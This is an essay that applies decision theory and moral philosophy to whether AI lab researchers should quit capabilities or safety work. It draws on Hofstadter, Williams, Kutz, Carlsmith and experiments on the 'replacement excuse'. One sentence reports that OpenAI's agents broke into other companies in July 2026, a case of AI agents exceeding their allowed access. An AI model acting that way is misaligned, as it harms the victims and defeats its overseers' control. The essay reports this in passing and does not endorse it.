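Two people who reason identically are in separate rooms. Each can take $1,000, but doing so costs the other $5,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if both take the money, each ends up $4,000 worse off than if neither had. If each knows that the other will reason the same way, then either both will take the money or both will refuse it, and refusing is better.

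The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking "superrationality" in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers* (1983), a column for *Scientific American*. He had asked 20 friends to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that would apply to each of the other 19. If two friends both cooperated, each would get $3, and if both defected, each would get $1. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Hofstadter hoped his friends would see that they were all in the same position and cooperate, which would have earned them $57 each. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

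### Three decision theories

Under causal decision theory, people should compare what their options would cause. Nothing that happens in one room affects the other, so a selfish person should take the $1,000, even when playing against an exact copy of themselves.

Evidential decision theory tells people to choose the option that would be the best news. Let c be how much more likely the other person is to take the money if this one takes it than if this one refuses. Taking the money is then better than refusing by

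$1,000 − $5,000 × c

so a selfish person should refuse if c is above 0.2. For exact copies, c is 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third approach in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). It treats a decision as the output of a procedure that several people may be using, and recommends the output that would be best if all of them produced it. Two people who reason identically are using the same procedure, so both should refuse.

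The evidential and functional theories can disagree when a choice and an outcome are correlated because something else causes both. Suppose an anxious temperament makes researchers more likely to quit and also damages their hearts. Quitting is then evidence of heart damage, and the simplest evidential theory counts this against quitting. Functional decision theory doesn't, because a heart doesn't run a decision procedure. Evidential theorists usually reply that researchers who already know they are anxious learn nothing more about their hearts by quitting.

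### From 10 microdooms to 2,000

Suppose 1,000 capabilities researchers are weighing the same facts, and each departure would remove 10 microdooms. If c is now how much more likely each colleague is to leave if this researcher does, the evidential theory values the researcher's departure at

10 × (1 + 999 × c)

microdooms. With c at 0.2, that is 2,008. It comes to almost the same thing if 200 colleagues are certain to choose as this researcher does and the others' choices are unrelated, since 201 departures remove 2,010 microdooms, or about 16 million expected deaths.

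A causal decision theorist counts the 10 microdooms and not the 2,000. If 300 colleagues are going to leave, the total is 3,010 microdooms if this researcher leaves too and 3,000 if they stay. If 50 are going to leave, the totals are 510 and 500. The researcher doesn't know how many will leave, but their own departure adds 10 either way. Their choice may be evidence of what their colleagues will do, but it doesn't affect what they do, just as umbrellas in the street are evidence of rain but don't cause it.

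Critics of the causal view reply that some of these cases can't happen. If 200 colleagues are certain to decide as the researcher does, they will never leave while the researcher stays, so comparing the two totals is pointless. The causal theorist thinks the comparison still shows what the researcher controls. Philosophers have argued about this for decades without settling it.

Multiplying by 201 also assumes that every decision has the same effect, which is only approximately true in the logarithmic model of the safety field. If the first of 201 departures from a field of 1,100 safety researchers adds 10 microdooms, all 201 add about 2,200, compared with 2,010 from multiplying. If 201 people joined instead, they would remove about 1,850.

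Even the larger number makes little difference to a selfish person. If a researcher values their own life at $10 million, avoiding 2,010 microdooms is worth $20,100 to them, less than a week's average pay at Anthropic. In the earlier example, builders each gained $500,000 from their jobs. About 5,000 of them would have to make the same choice before any one had a selfish reason to stop.

For someone who cares equally about everybody, correlation multiplies the sacrifices as well as the benefits. If one researcher's departure is evidence that 200 others will leave, then 201 people give up their jobs to remove 2,010 microdooms, which is the same ratio as one person giving up a job to remove 10. An impartial person can therefore often ignore correlation. A commenter in the online discussion *Stop pushing the bus* reached a similar conclusion about a proposed researchers' strike, writing that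 "you can just make the decision alone".

Correlation between researchers' decisions matters to an impartial person when a group achieves more per head than its members would separately. Suppose a lab replaces 80% of the lost work when one person leaves, but only 40% when 201 people leave at once. Someone who leaves alone then removes two microdooms, while each of the 201 removes six, three times as much for the same sacrifice.

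### How alike are the researchers?

No researcher has exact copies, but the formula also applies to colleagues whose decisions are only partly correlated. With 999 colleagues, a correlation (c) of just 0.01 raises the value of leaving from 10 microdooms to 110. Even a very small correlation would therefore matter a great deal to anyone who accepts the evidential theory, but it is hard to show that one exists.

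People who read the same news often act alike, but most of that correlation disappears once a researcher has read the news too. Suppose a secret safety test is equally likely to go well or badly. Each researcher who learns the result has a 60% chance of leaving if it went badly and a 20% chance if it went well, and they decide independently. For an outsider who hasn't seen the result, the chance that any other researcher will leave is 50% if one researcher leaves and 33% if that researcher stays, so c is about 0.17. For a researcher who has seen the result, c is zero. The researcher's own choice can carry further weight only if others reason similarly from the facts they already share.

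The evidence for that kind of similarity is weak. Hofstadter's friends were clever and had received the same letter, but split 14 to 6. Coxon and Hubinger had similar fears about the same company, but one left and the other stayed. Researchers who have heard of superrationality and take it seriously may be more alike, but they are probably a small part of the workforce.

People who reason alike can still act differently if they choose at random. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, one of 20 people wins a billion dollars if exactly one of them sends a telegram. If they all reach the same answer, either everyone sends one or nobody does. Their best plan is for each to roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only on one particular number, which gives them a 38% chance of success. Suppose a safety team of 50 thinks that ten resignations would be a powerful warning but that 50 would leave nobody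 to test the next model. Each member should then make a random choice with a one-in-five chance of leaving, and those who end up staying have done their part.

### People who will race whatever happens

Carlsmith has considered whether this reasoning means Anthropic should unilaterally stop building AI, as the policy it would like every lab to follow. He thinks it doesn't, because statements by some companies and would-be competitors suggest they would build AI whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't correlated with those of a worried lab, so that lab's decision to stop is no evidence that they will stop. Carlsmith finds it less natural to adopt a theory on which people should follow the policy these developers would choose if they were wiser.

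For individuals, this objection reduces the number of people in the group. If 400 of the 1,000 researchers will build AI regardless, 599 colleagues remain, and with c at 0.2 the value of leaving falls from 2,008 microdooms to about 1,200, still far more than the 10 from leaving alone. Correlation also multiplies harm, which is the greater danger. In the earlier example of two evenly matched labs, a resignation from the more careful one added two microdooms a year because it helped the less careful one win. If 200 colleagues at the careful lab leave as well, the group adds about 400 a year.

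This is a realistic worry, because concern is unevenly spread across labs. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that nearly half the signatories of July's petition on pacing AI came from Anthropic, and that xAI was conspicuously missing. The people most likely to reason alike about leaving may therefore be concentrated in the lab whose weakening would help the least.

But a careful lab shouldn't assume too quickly that it alone reasons this way. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes "SURA" (stop unilaterally, raise awareness), the view that worried lab staff should quit at once and tell the world why. He wants to keep open a plan in which responsible companies race ahead and spend their lead on safety, though he also supports a global pause, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott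 on SURA*, replies that this plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans for American dominance, since both rest on the argument that AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first. If several labs each believe they are the good guys, their decisions to accept that argument are correlated, and a lab that accepts it has some reason to expect its rivals to do the same.

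Racers may also change their minds. Axios described Sam Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, yet after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, he said that the industry might have to pace development. *A frontier AI company should shut down* questions whether rivals would carry on if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because its product was too dangerous. Any such effect on rivals would be ordinary causal influence, which a causal decision theorist can also count.

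### If the outcome is already settled

Correlation also came up in a stranger argument among people who work on AI safety. One of them suspected that luck could save a civilisation on course to fail in fewer than one in 2^75 of its possible futures. A sceptic asked why anyone who believed this would work on safety instead of paying for mosquito nets. The sceptic suggested that the believer's choices might be correlated with those of similar people in other worlds, where the outcome was still undecided.

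The believer could answer more simply that an outcome can be inevitable because of what people will choose, even if nobody knows what that outcome is. Someone who will pass tomorrow's exam only because they revise tonight has no reason to skip revising, even if physics already determines that they will revise.

The sceptics objected that luck also affects how much work people do. A chance infection might keep a researcher from working for a week. If a week of that person's work changes the risk by even one part in ten trillion, then luck can change it by at least that much, which is nearly four billion times as large as one in 2^75. So a researcher who expects their work to make a difference can't also think that luck makes almost no difference. The believer accepted that only worlds where survival still depends on people's choices give anyone a reason to act. The appeal to other worlds wouldn't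 help the survival argument anyway, because a researcher who wants to live cares about surviving in this world.

### "What if everyone did that?"

Superrationality is easy to confuse with Immanuel Kant's rule, from his *Groundwork* (1785), that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Unlike superrationality, Kant's rule doesn't depend on predicting what others will do. If a researcher knows that no colleague reasons as they do, c is zero and superrationality adds nothing to the 10 microdooms, but the researcher can still ask what would happen if everyone left.

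The answer depends on how the researcher describes the principle. "Leave safety work for a more pleasant job" seems to fail, because if everyone followed it, nobody would be left to do safety work. "Become a safety researcher" also fails, because if everyone followed it, nobody would grow food. Everyone could follow "Do safety work if you are good at it and the field is short of people", and that principle permits many researchers to leave.

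Acting on a principle that others ignore can also do harm. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two rival countries. If neither rushes to build superintelligence, the risk of extinction is 10%. If your country builds it first, the risk is 50%, and if the other does, it is 60%. If your country waits while its rival rushes, it ensures a 60% risk, when it might have won the race and faced 50%. Carlsmith still says that one reason an actor might drop out is to enact a policy for everyone in its position, even if it doesn't expect them to follow it.

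The philosopher Donald Regan tried to avoid both problems in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). In his main example, two people can each push a button. The world gains 10 units of value if both push, 6 if neither does and nothing if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best they could given the other's choice, but they have missed the best outcome. Regan's "co-operative utilitarianism" tells people to find out who else is willing to cooperate, predict what everyone else will do, and then carry out the best joint plan available to those who are willing.

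On this view, Carlsmith's two countries should both wait if both are willing. If one will rush regardless, the other should do whatever is best given that. Likewise, if only 300 of the 1,000 researchers are willing to act, they should look for the best plan for 300, which might be for 50 to resign and 250 to stay. This view doesn't require anyone's choice to be evidence of anyone else's. But willing researchers have to be able to identify one another, which is difficult when they could lose their jobs for admitting they are willing.

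### Conditional pledges

A pledge can let willing people act together even if they don't accept an unusual decision theory. Suppose the two people in separate rooms can each sign a binding promise to refuse the money if the other signs too. Signing costs nothing if the other person doesn't sign and saves each of them $4,000 if the other person does, so even a selfish causal decision theorist should sign.

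Conditional pledges work less neatly in larger groups. Suppose a researcher pledges to leave if 200 others make the same pledge. If fewer than 200 others sign, the researcher's signature has no effect. If exactly 200 do, it triggers all 201 departures, so the researcher causes a reduction of 2,010 microdooms. If more than 200 do, the others will leave anyway, so the researcher loses their job and the signature causes a reduction of only 10 microdooms.

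A researcher might be willing to give up their job to remove 500 microdooms but not to remove 10. They gain from signing if exactly 200 others sign and lose if more do. On these numbers, they should sign only if exactly 200 others signing is at least about a third as likely as more than 200 signing. In a workforce of 1,000 it probably isn't, so they will hope that others sign instead.

The organisers could prevent free-riding by naming 201 people and requiring all of them to sign, but then a single refusal would defeat the pledge. A looser threshold suits people who would gladly leave for 10 microdooms' worth of good, or who don't want to quit alone.

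Nobody seems to have opened such a pledge to AI staff, but *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one. Each signatory would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for a set number of months if enough employees of every frontier lab sign. They could take a sabbatical, stop work against company policy, or come to work but do only safety projects. A website would verify signatories' employment and publish a running total for each lab without naming the lab. It would keep signatories' names secret unless the pledge took effect.

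The person who made the proposal can't lead the project and wants to start by surveying staff on what they would be willing to sign. They admit they know of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Many researchers at American labs are foreigners, and those on common work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. Money is also an obstacle. *What if AI safety employees unionised* doubts that a large fraction of lab staff would give up unvested stock options.

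So far, lab employees have signed only requests, such as July's petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Earlier in the year, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse Pentagon demands that Anthropic had rejected (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The staff's letter said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The organisers verified signatures and let people remain anonymous, which is part of what a conditional pledge would need.

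Requiring staff at every lab to sign, as the proposal does, would keep the careful labs from losing their staff while the others raced on. It would also let the staff of any one lab block the pledge, and xAI was the one lab on the proposal's list conspicuously missing from July's petition. Dropping xAI would make the pledge easier to trigger but less useful. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would require some of their staff to walk out too.

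## Can it be wrong to take part if leaving would change nothing?

Suppose a capabilities researcher knows that quitting would have no effect. An equally good successor would start the next morning, no colleague would quit too, and no journalist would report it. Many people would still feel uneasy about staying, and some philosophers think the unease is justified.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support them, which makes it hard to look after their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and if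 George declines, the post will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly.

George's replacement rate is therefore above 100%, because the other man would do more of the harmful work than George. Lab employees who expect a more reckless successor are in the same position. Politicians make this argument too. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) cites Boris Johnson's 2016 defence of British arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He told parliament that if Britain stopped, other Western countries with fewer compunctions would soon supply the weapons.

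Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, should say that George ought to take the job. Williams doubted this was the right answer, and he objected even more to how utilitarians reach it. They hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so the other man's weapons count against George if he declines. His opposition to weapons then becomes one preference to weigh among many. But George has built his life around convictions like that one. Williams thought utilitarians cut George off from his own actions by requiring him to drop these convictions whenever other people's plans make that efficient. He called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the unity of a person's convictions and conduct.

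Williams thought that other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives, and their captain offers to free 19 if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should. A researcher who stays at a lab to keep out a more reckless successor might resemble Jim more than George, if staying would save hundreds of lives in expectation. But the researcher can only guess how a successor would behave, and so is less certain of saving anyone than Jim, who can see the captives.

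Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have accused people like George of moral self-indulgence. They argue that if the other man's weapons kill more people, George's refusal will be no comfort to the victims. Williams replied in a later essay that the charge fits someone preoccupied with their own purity, but George may be thinking only about the weapons.

Other consequentialists agree that George may refuse, but for a different reason. In real life, he can't be sure who will get the post or how taking it would change him. People with a firm habit of refusing harmful work may do more good over a lifetime than people who reconsider whenever someone offers them a salary and a reason to accept. 80,000 Hours recommends a similar rule, which is to avoid jobs that mainly speed up AI progress, but it allows exceptions when a job's other effects reduce risk by more than the faster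 progress adds.

Integrity is a reason to refuse only for people who already oppose the work. The man who would take George's place has no such convictions to betray, and neither does an engineer happily training larger models. If it is wrong for them to take part, it must be because of what the group is doing.

### Sharing responsibility for what a group does

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand British and American aircraft took part, and about 25,000 people died. Hardly any crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm on its own. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, almost nobody who flew to Dresden would bear much responsibility.

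Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, however little their own share matters. They needn't want the result. For example, a navigator on a bombing raid may wish he were at home, but he still intends to do his part. Kutz doesn't think everyone is accountable in the same way, so survivors could reasonably demand more from the commander who chose the target than from the navigator.

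By the same reasoning, Kutz can hold both of Parfit's gunmen accountable for the man's death if they were acting together, although neither made a difference to it.

A capabilities researcher intends to do their part in building more powerful AI. If the lab wrongly adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, then under Kutz's account the researcher is accountable for taking part in all of it, even if their own work adds only 0.1 microdooms a year. This accountability can't be used to calculate the odds, because the lab adds only one percentage point even if 5,000 employees are all accountable for it.

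The account applies only if the joint project is wrong, and someone who thinks their lab makes the world safer will deny that it is. Since no disaster has happened yet, the wrong would have to be exposing people to a risk they haven't agreed to, as a drunk driver does even when he gets home safely.

Safety staff may seem just as complicit as other staff, since they work for the same company and hold the same shares. A munitions factory might employ an engineer who designs shells and a safety officer who stops the building from exploding. The officer protects the town but also keeps the factory running. The town's residents might not be grateful for that protection if they would be safer with neither the officer nor the factory.

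Whether taking part is wrong depends on whether the work would still be useful if the lab stopped building larger models. Developing a method for detecting deception in AI systems would be, particularly if the lab published it, but training a chatbot to follow customers' instructions mostly would not. Release testing is harder to classify. There would be nothing to test without new models, but a tester whose bad result can delay a release can also obstruct the project. If managers release the model whatever the result, the tester is just completing a step in the launch.

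When a capabilities researcher succeeds, the joint project becomes more dangerous, whereas a safety researcher's success should make it less dangerous. This difference matters morally, but a job title doesn't guarantee it. A safety researcher whose main achievement is a more saleable product is in the same moral position as a capabilities researcher.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

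When Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in November 2025, he made points that many of the company's critics could accept. He gave disaster a double-digit probability and wrote that Anthropic might well play an important part in it. He also wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that everyone who works there should face this directly.

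Carlsmith nevertheless thought Anthropic's expected effect was positive. A frontier lab can study the most advanced models and publish what it finds, set safety practices that rivals copy, and argue for regulation with unusual credibility. He thought Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to do these things, and that the benefits outweighed the harm from intensifying the race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but added that a fair comparison would have to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

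Carlsmith's decision didn't depend on that judgement. He accepted that a new employee will, by default, strengthen whatever the company is doing, and so will probably do harm at a harmful company. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. He knew people doing safety work at institutions he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thought they were right to work there.

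He recognised that a job can do good and still be wrong to take, and that correlated choices complicate the matter, but here he relied mainly on a strong intuition that colleagues such as Evan Hubinger are acting rightly. Kutz could agree that Hubinger should stay and still ask what Hubinger owes the people the company puts at risk. Someone may be justified in taking part and also have a duty to speak publicly about the danger or press for the company to stop.

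Critics think that a respected safety researcher who joins a lab lends it approval as well as skill. Outsiders may assume that the company must be trustworthy if someone so worried was willing to join. Carlsmith conceded that this was partly unavoidable and listed his disagreements with Anthropic to limit it, but far more people will hear that he joined than will read the list.

The objection about skill is more serious, because safety work can also help to sell the next model. Carlsmith's job was to help write the document that describes how the Claude models should behave, and a model with good judgement and a pleasant character is easier to sell. He also raised the doubt that the greatest danger may come from AIs that disobey such a document, however well people write it. He gave this some weight but thought the work was worth trying.

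Critics also expect a lab to change what its employees think and say. Carlsmith arranged to write freely about AI if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, though he needed approval to write about his work at the company. He said that if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

A reader asked why someone who might have to argue against releasing a model would accept shares that could lose value as a result. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would take the shares for now and keep reviewing the decision. He wanted to be able to donate and help his family, and he also cared about his own security and freedom. Another Anthropic employee wrote that they had hardly ever noticed their shares affecting their judgement, but a reader pointed out that people often don't notice what biases them.

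Much of this dispute is about what Anthropic would do if safety became very expensive. If the company would stop when it should, Carlsmith's case is strong. He thought it might someday need to stop, and wished he were more confident that it would.

### What people do when they have an excuse

Falk and colleagues tested how people behave when their own choice probably won't matter. They gave 124 people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Anyone who took the money knew a laboratory would gas the mouse and had watched a video of the procedure. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. If even one member took the money, all eight mice would die. Members chose simultaneously, and only those who chose the €10 received it.

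Among those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups, 58.6% did, and every mouse died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been gassed, as the participants learned afterwards, so the experiment saved some of them.)

A person in a group could save the mice only if all seven others refused the money. With 41.4% refusing, the chance of that was 0.414^7, or about 0.2%. Refusing the €10 therefore saved about a sixtieth of a mouse on average, compared with one mouse for someone who decided alone. Yet the share who took the money was only 13 percentage points higher in groups, perhaps because participants greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal. Their median guess was 10%, at which a refusal would save 0.8 mice on average, almost as many as when deciding alone.

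Experience made people in groups more selfish. Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 for oneself and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. The share who took the money was 39.7% among people who decided alone and 58.3% in groups. When the groups chose again after learning that someone had destroyed their joint donation, the share rose to 70.8%, while it hardly changed among people who decided alone. In another version, group members chose one after another and could see earlier choices. Once somebody had taken the money, about 95% of those who followed took it too.

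In both experiments, about 18% of the people who saw no chance that their choice would change the outcome still turned down the money. They may have been acting on principle, or a few may have misunderstood the rules.

The economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied the "replacement excuse", the claim that if I don't do it, someone else will. They compared how often people took a selfish action when another participant could take it instead and when nobody else could. In an early version of their paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that the excuse made people more selfish only if no social norm condemned the action. In the 2023 version, they wrote more cautiously that a clear norm "can limit" the excuse's effect.

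In the experiments that Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman report in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, a norm against harmful trades didn't prevent them. Five buyers and five sellers traded with one another, and every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When each person could make only one trade, 16% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing. When each could make up to three, 32% did. When any trader could serve the whole market, so that others could easily replace someone who held back, 83% did. Participants considered the trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so most of those in the last one were apparently doing something they thought improper.

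These results make it hard to predict how lab staff would behave if their profession came to condemn capabilities work. The profession has no such norm now, so even Bartling and Özdemir's findings suggest that the excuse has plenty of influence on them.

### Is the excuse a rationalisation?

Falk and colleagues found little sign that participants were rationalising, that is, accepting an argument because it was convenient. If participants had changed their beliefs to justify taking the money, they should have underestimated their chance of being pivotal, but they overestimated it. Observers with nothing at stake made similar estimates. Many participants seem simply to have acted on what they believed about the others.

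Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, found something closer to rationalisation in a survey experiment with 2,414 people in Germany. One of the choices was between a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 and a train journey for €110 that would emit far less carbon. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might, while others read that the seat might stay empty. These excuses contradict each other, but according to the preliminary results, both made people more likely to choose the flight, and the empty-seat excuse had the larger effect.

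The argument for staying similarly combines two excuses, that the employee is easy to replace when doing harm and that they are hard to replace when doing good. An employee who finds each claim persuasive only when it favours staying has reason to doubt their own reasoning. It may help to ask whether they would accept the same argument from someone they consider reckless at a rival lab.

This doesn't show whether the excuse is a good one. People can believe a true claim for bad reasons, and the participants who thought their refusal would almost certainly save nothing were right. One greedy person was enough to kill all eight mice, so refusing saved none of them unless everybody refused. The same claim is less accurate at an AI lab, because each researcher who quits capabilities work removes a little risk whether or not others quit. The earlier estimate of 0.07 microdooms a year, after accounting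 for replacement, equals about 560 expected deaths a year.

A consequentialist could also say that each person who took the money chose correctly, given what the others did. Kutz would say that these people killed the mice together. The experiments can't show which view is right, because the two sides agree about everything that happened.

### Is there a duty to stay in safety work?

If it can be wrong to keep building AI when someone else would do it anyway, it might also be wrong to stop doing safety work when someone else could do it instead. Much depends on whether someone else actually would. If an equally good successor is ready to take over, a researcher deprives no one by leaving. The question is difficult when others could do the work but won't.

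Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that other people's inaction doesn't reduce a person's duty. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond must wade in, even if a dozen others are standing by. Liam Murphy replied in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people need only do what would be their fair share if everyone did theirs. A researcher who has spent ten years on safety has surely done more than a fair share of preventing extinction, so they could quit under Murphy's view. That view also seems to imply that if two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, you may save one and leave the other, which few people can accept.

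Many philosophers think people may give their own lives extra weight. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed that a person may multiply their own losses by some number before comparing them with the good they could do. This works well for everyday sacrifices but badly for extinction. Suppose an experienced researcher's departure adds 0.2 microdooms a year after accounting for their replacement, or 1,600 expected deaths. If each death takes away 40 years of life, that is 64,000 years lost. A researcher who counts a miserable year of staying as a year of life lost would have to multiply that loss by 64,000 to justify leaving.

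A multiplier that large would excuse almost any selfishness. It seems more plausible that there is a limit to how much of their life anyone must give up, whatever is at stake. A surgeon could save more patients by never taking a holiday, but we don't think it's wrong to take one. The limit applies more clearly to helping than to harming, so it is a better excuse for leaving safety work than for staying in capabilities work for the pay.

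Burnout often makes such sacrifices pointless. The figure of 0.2 microdooms applies to a researcher who would otherwise have kept working as well as before, and it counts on others making up for half of the lost work. If exhaustion has cut the researcher's output to a third, the field would get more done after they left, because others would replace half of what they used to do. Safety staff at the labs also face a strain that outsiders don't, because they have to keep asking whether their own job is doing harm, as 80,000 Hours notes.

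A long break may be better than either quitting or struggling on. If a researcher would remove 16 microdooms over a 40-year career, taking six months off means removing 0.2 fewer. Quitting for good with 20 years left means removing 8 fewer. For a tired researcher at that point, the break is worth taking if it lowers the chance of quitting by more than 2.5 percentage points.

Family is a different kind of reason, because parents owe their children care and can't give it up as they might their own comfort. At 0.4 microdooms a year, the work lowers each child's risk of death by about as much as skipping three car trips. That is too small a benefit to make up for a parent who is never at home, though some researchers will say they are working to keep their children alive. A researcher who neglects their family for this work therefore has to justify it by how it benefits everyone else's children.

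A researcher who is free to leave may still have a duty to hand over their work first. If they are the only person who understands a safety test, or have junior colleagues who depend on them, spending a month writing instructions and finding those colleagues a new supervisor could prevent much of the loss their departure would cause. Illness or a family emergency may excuse them from this duty, but a better job offer wouldn't.
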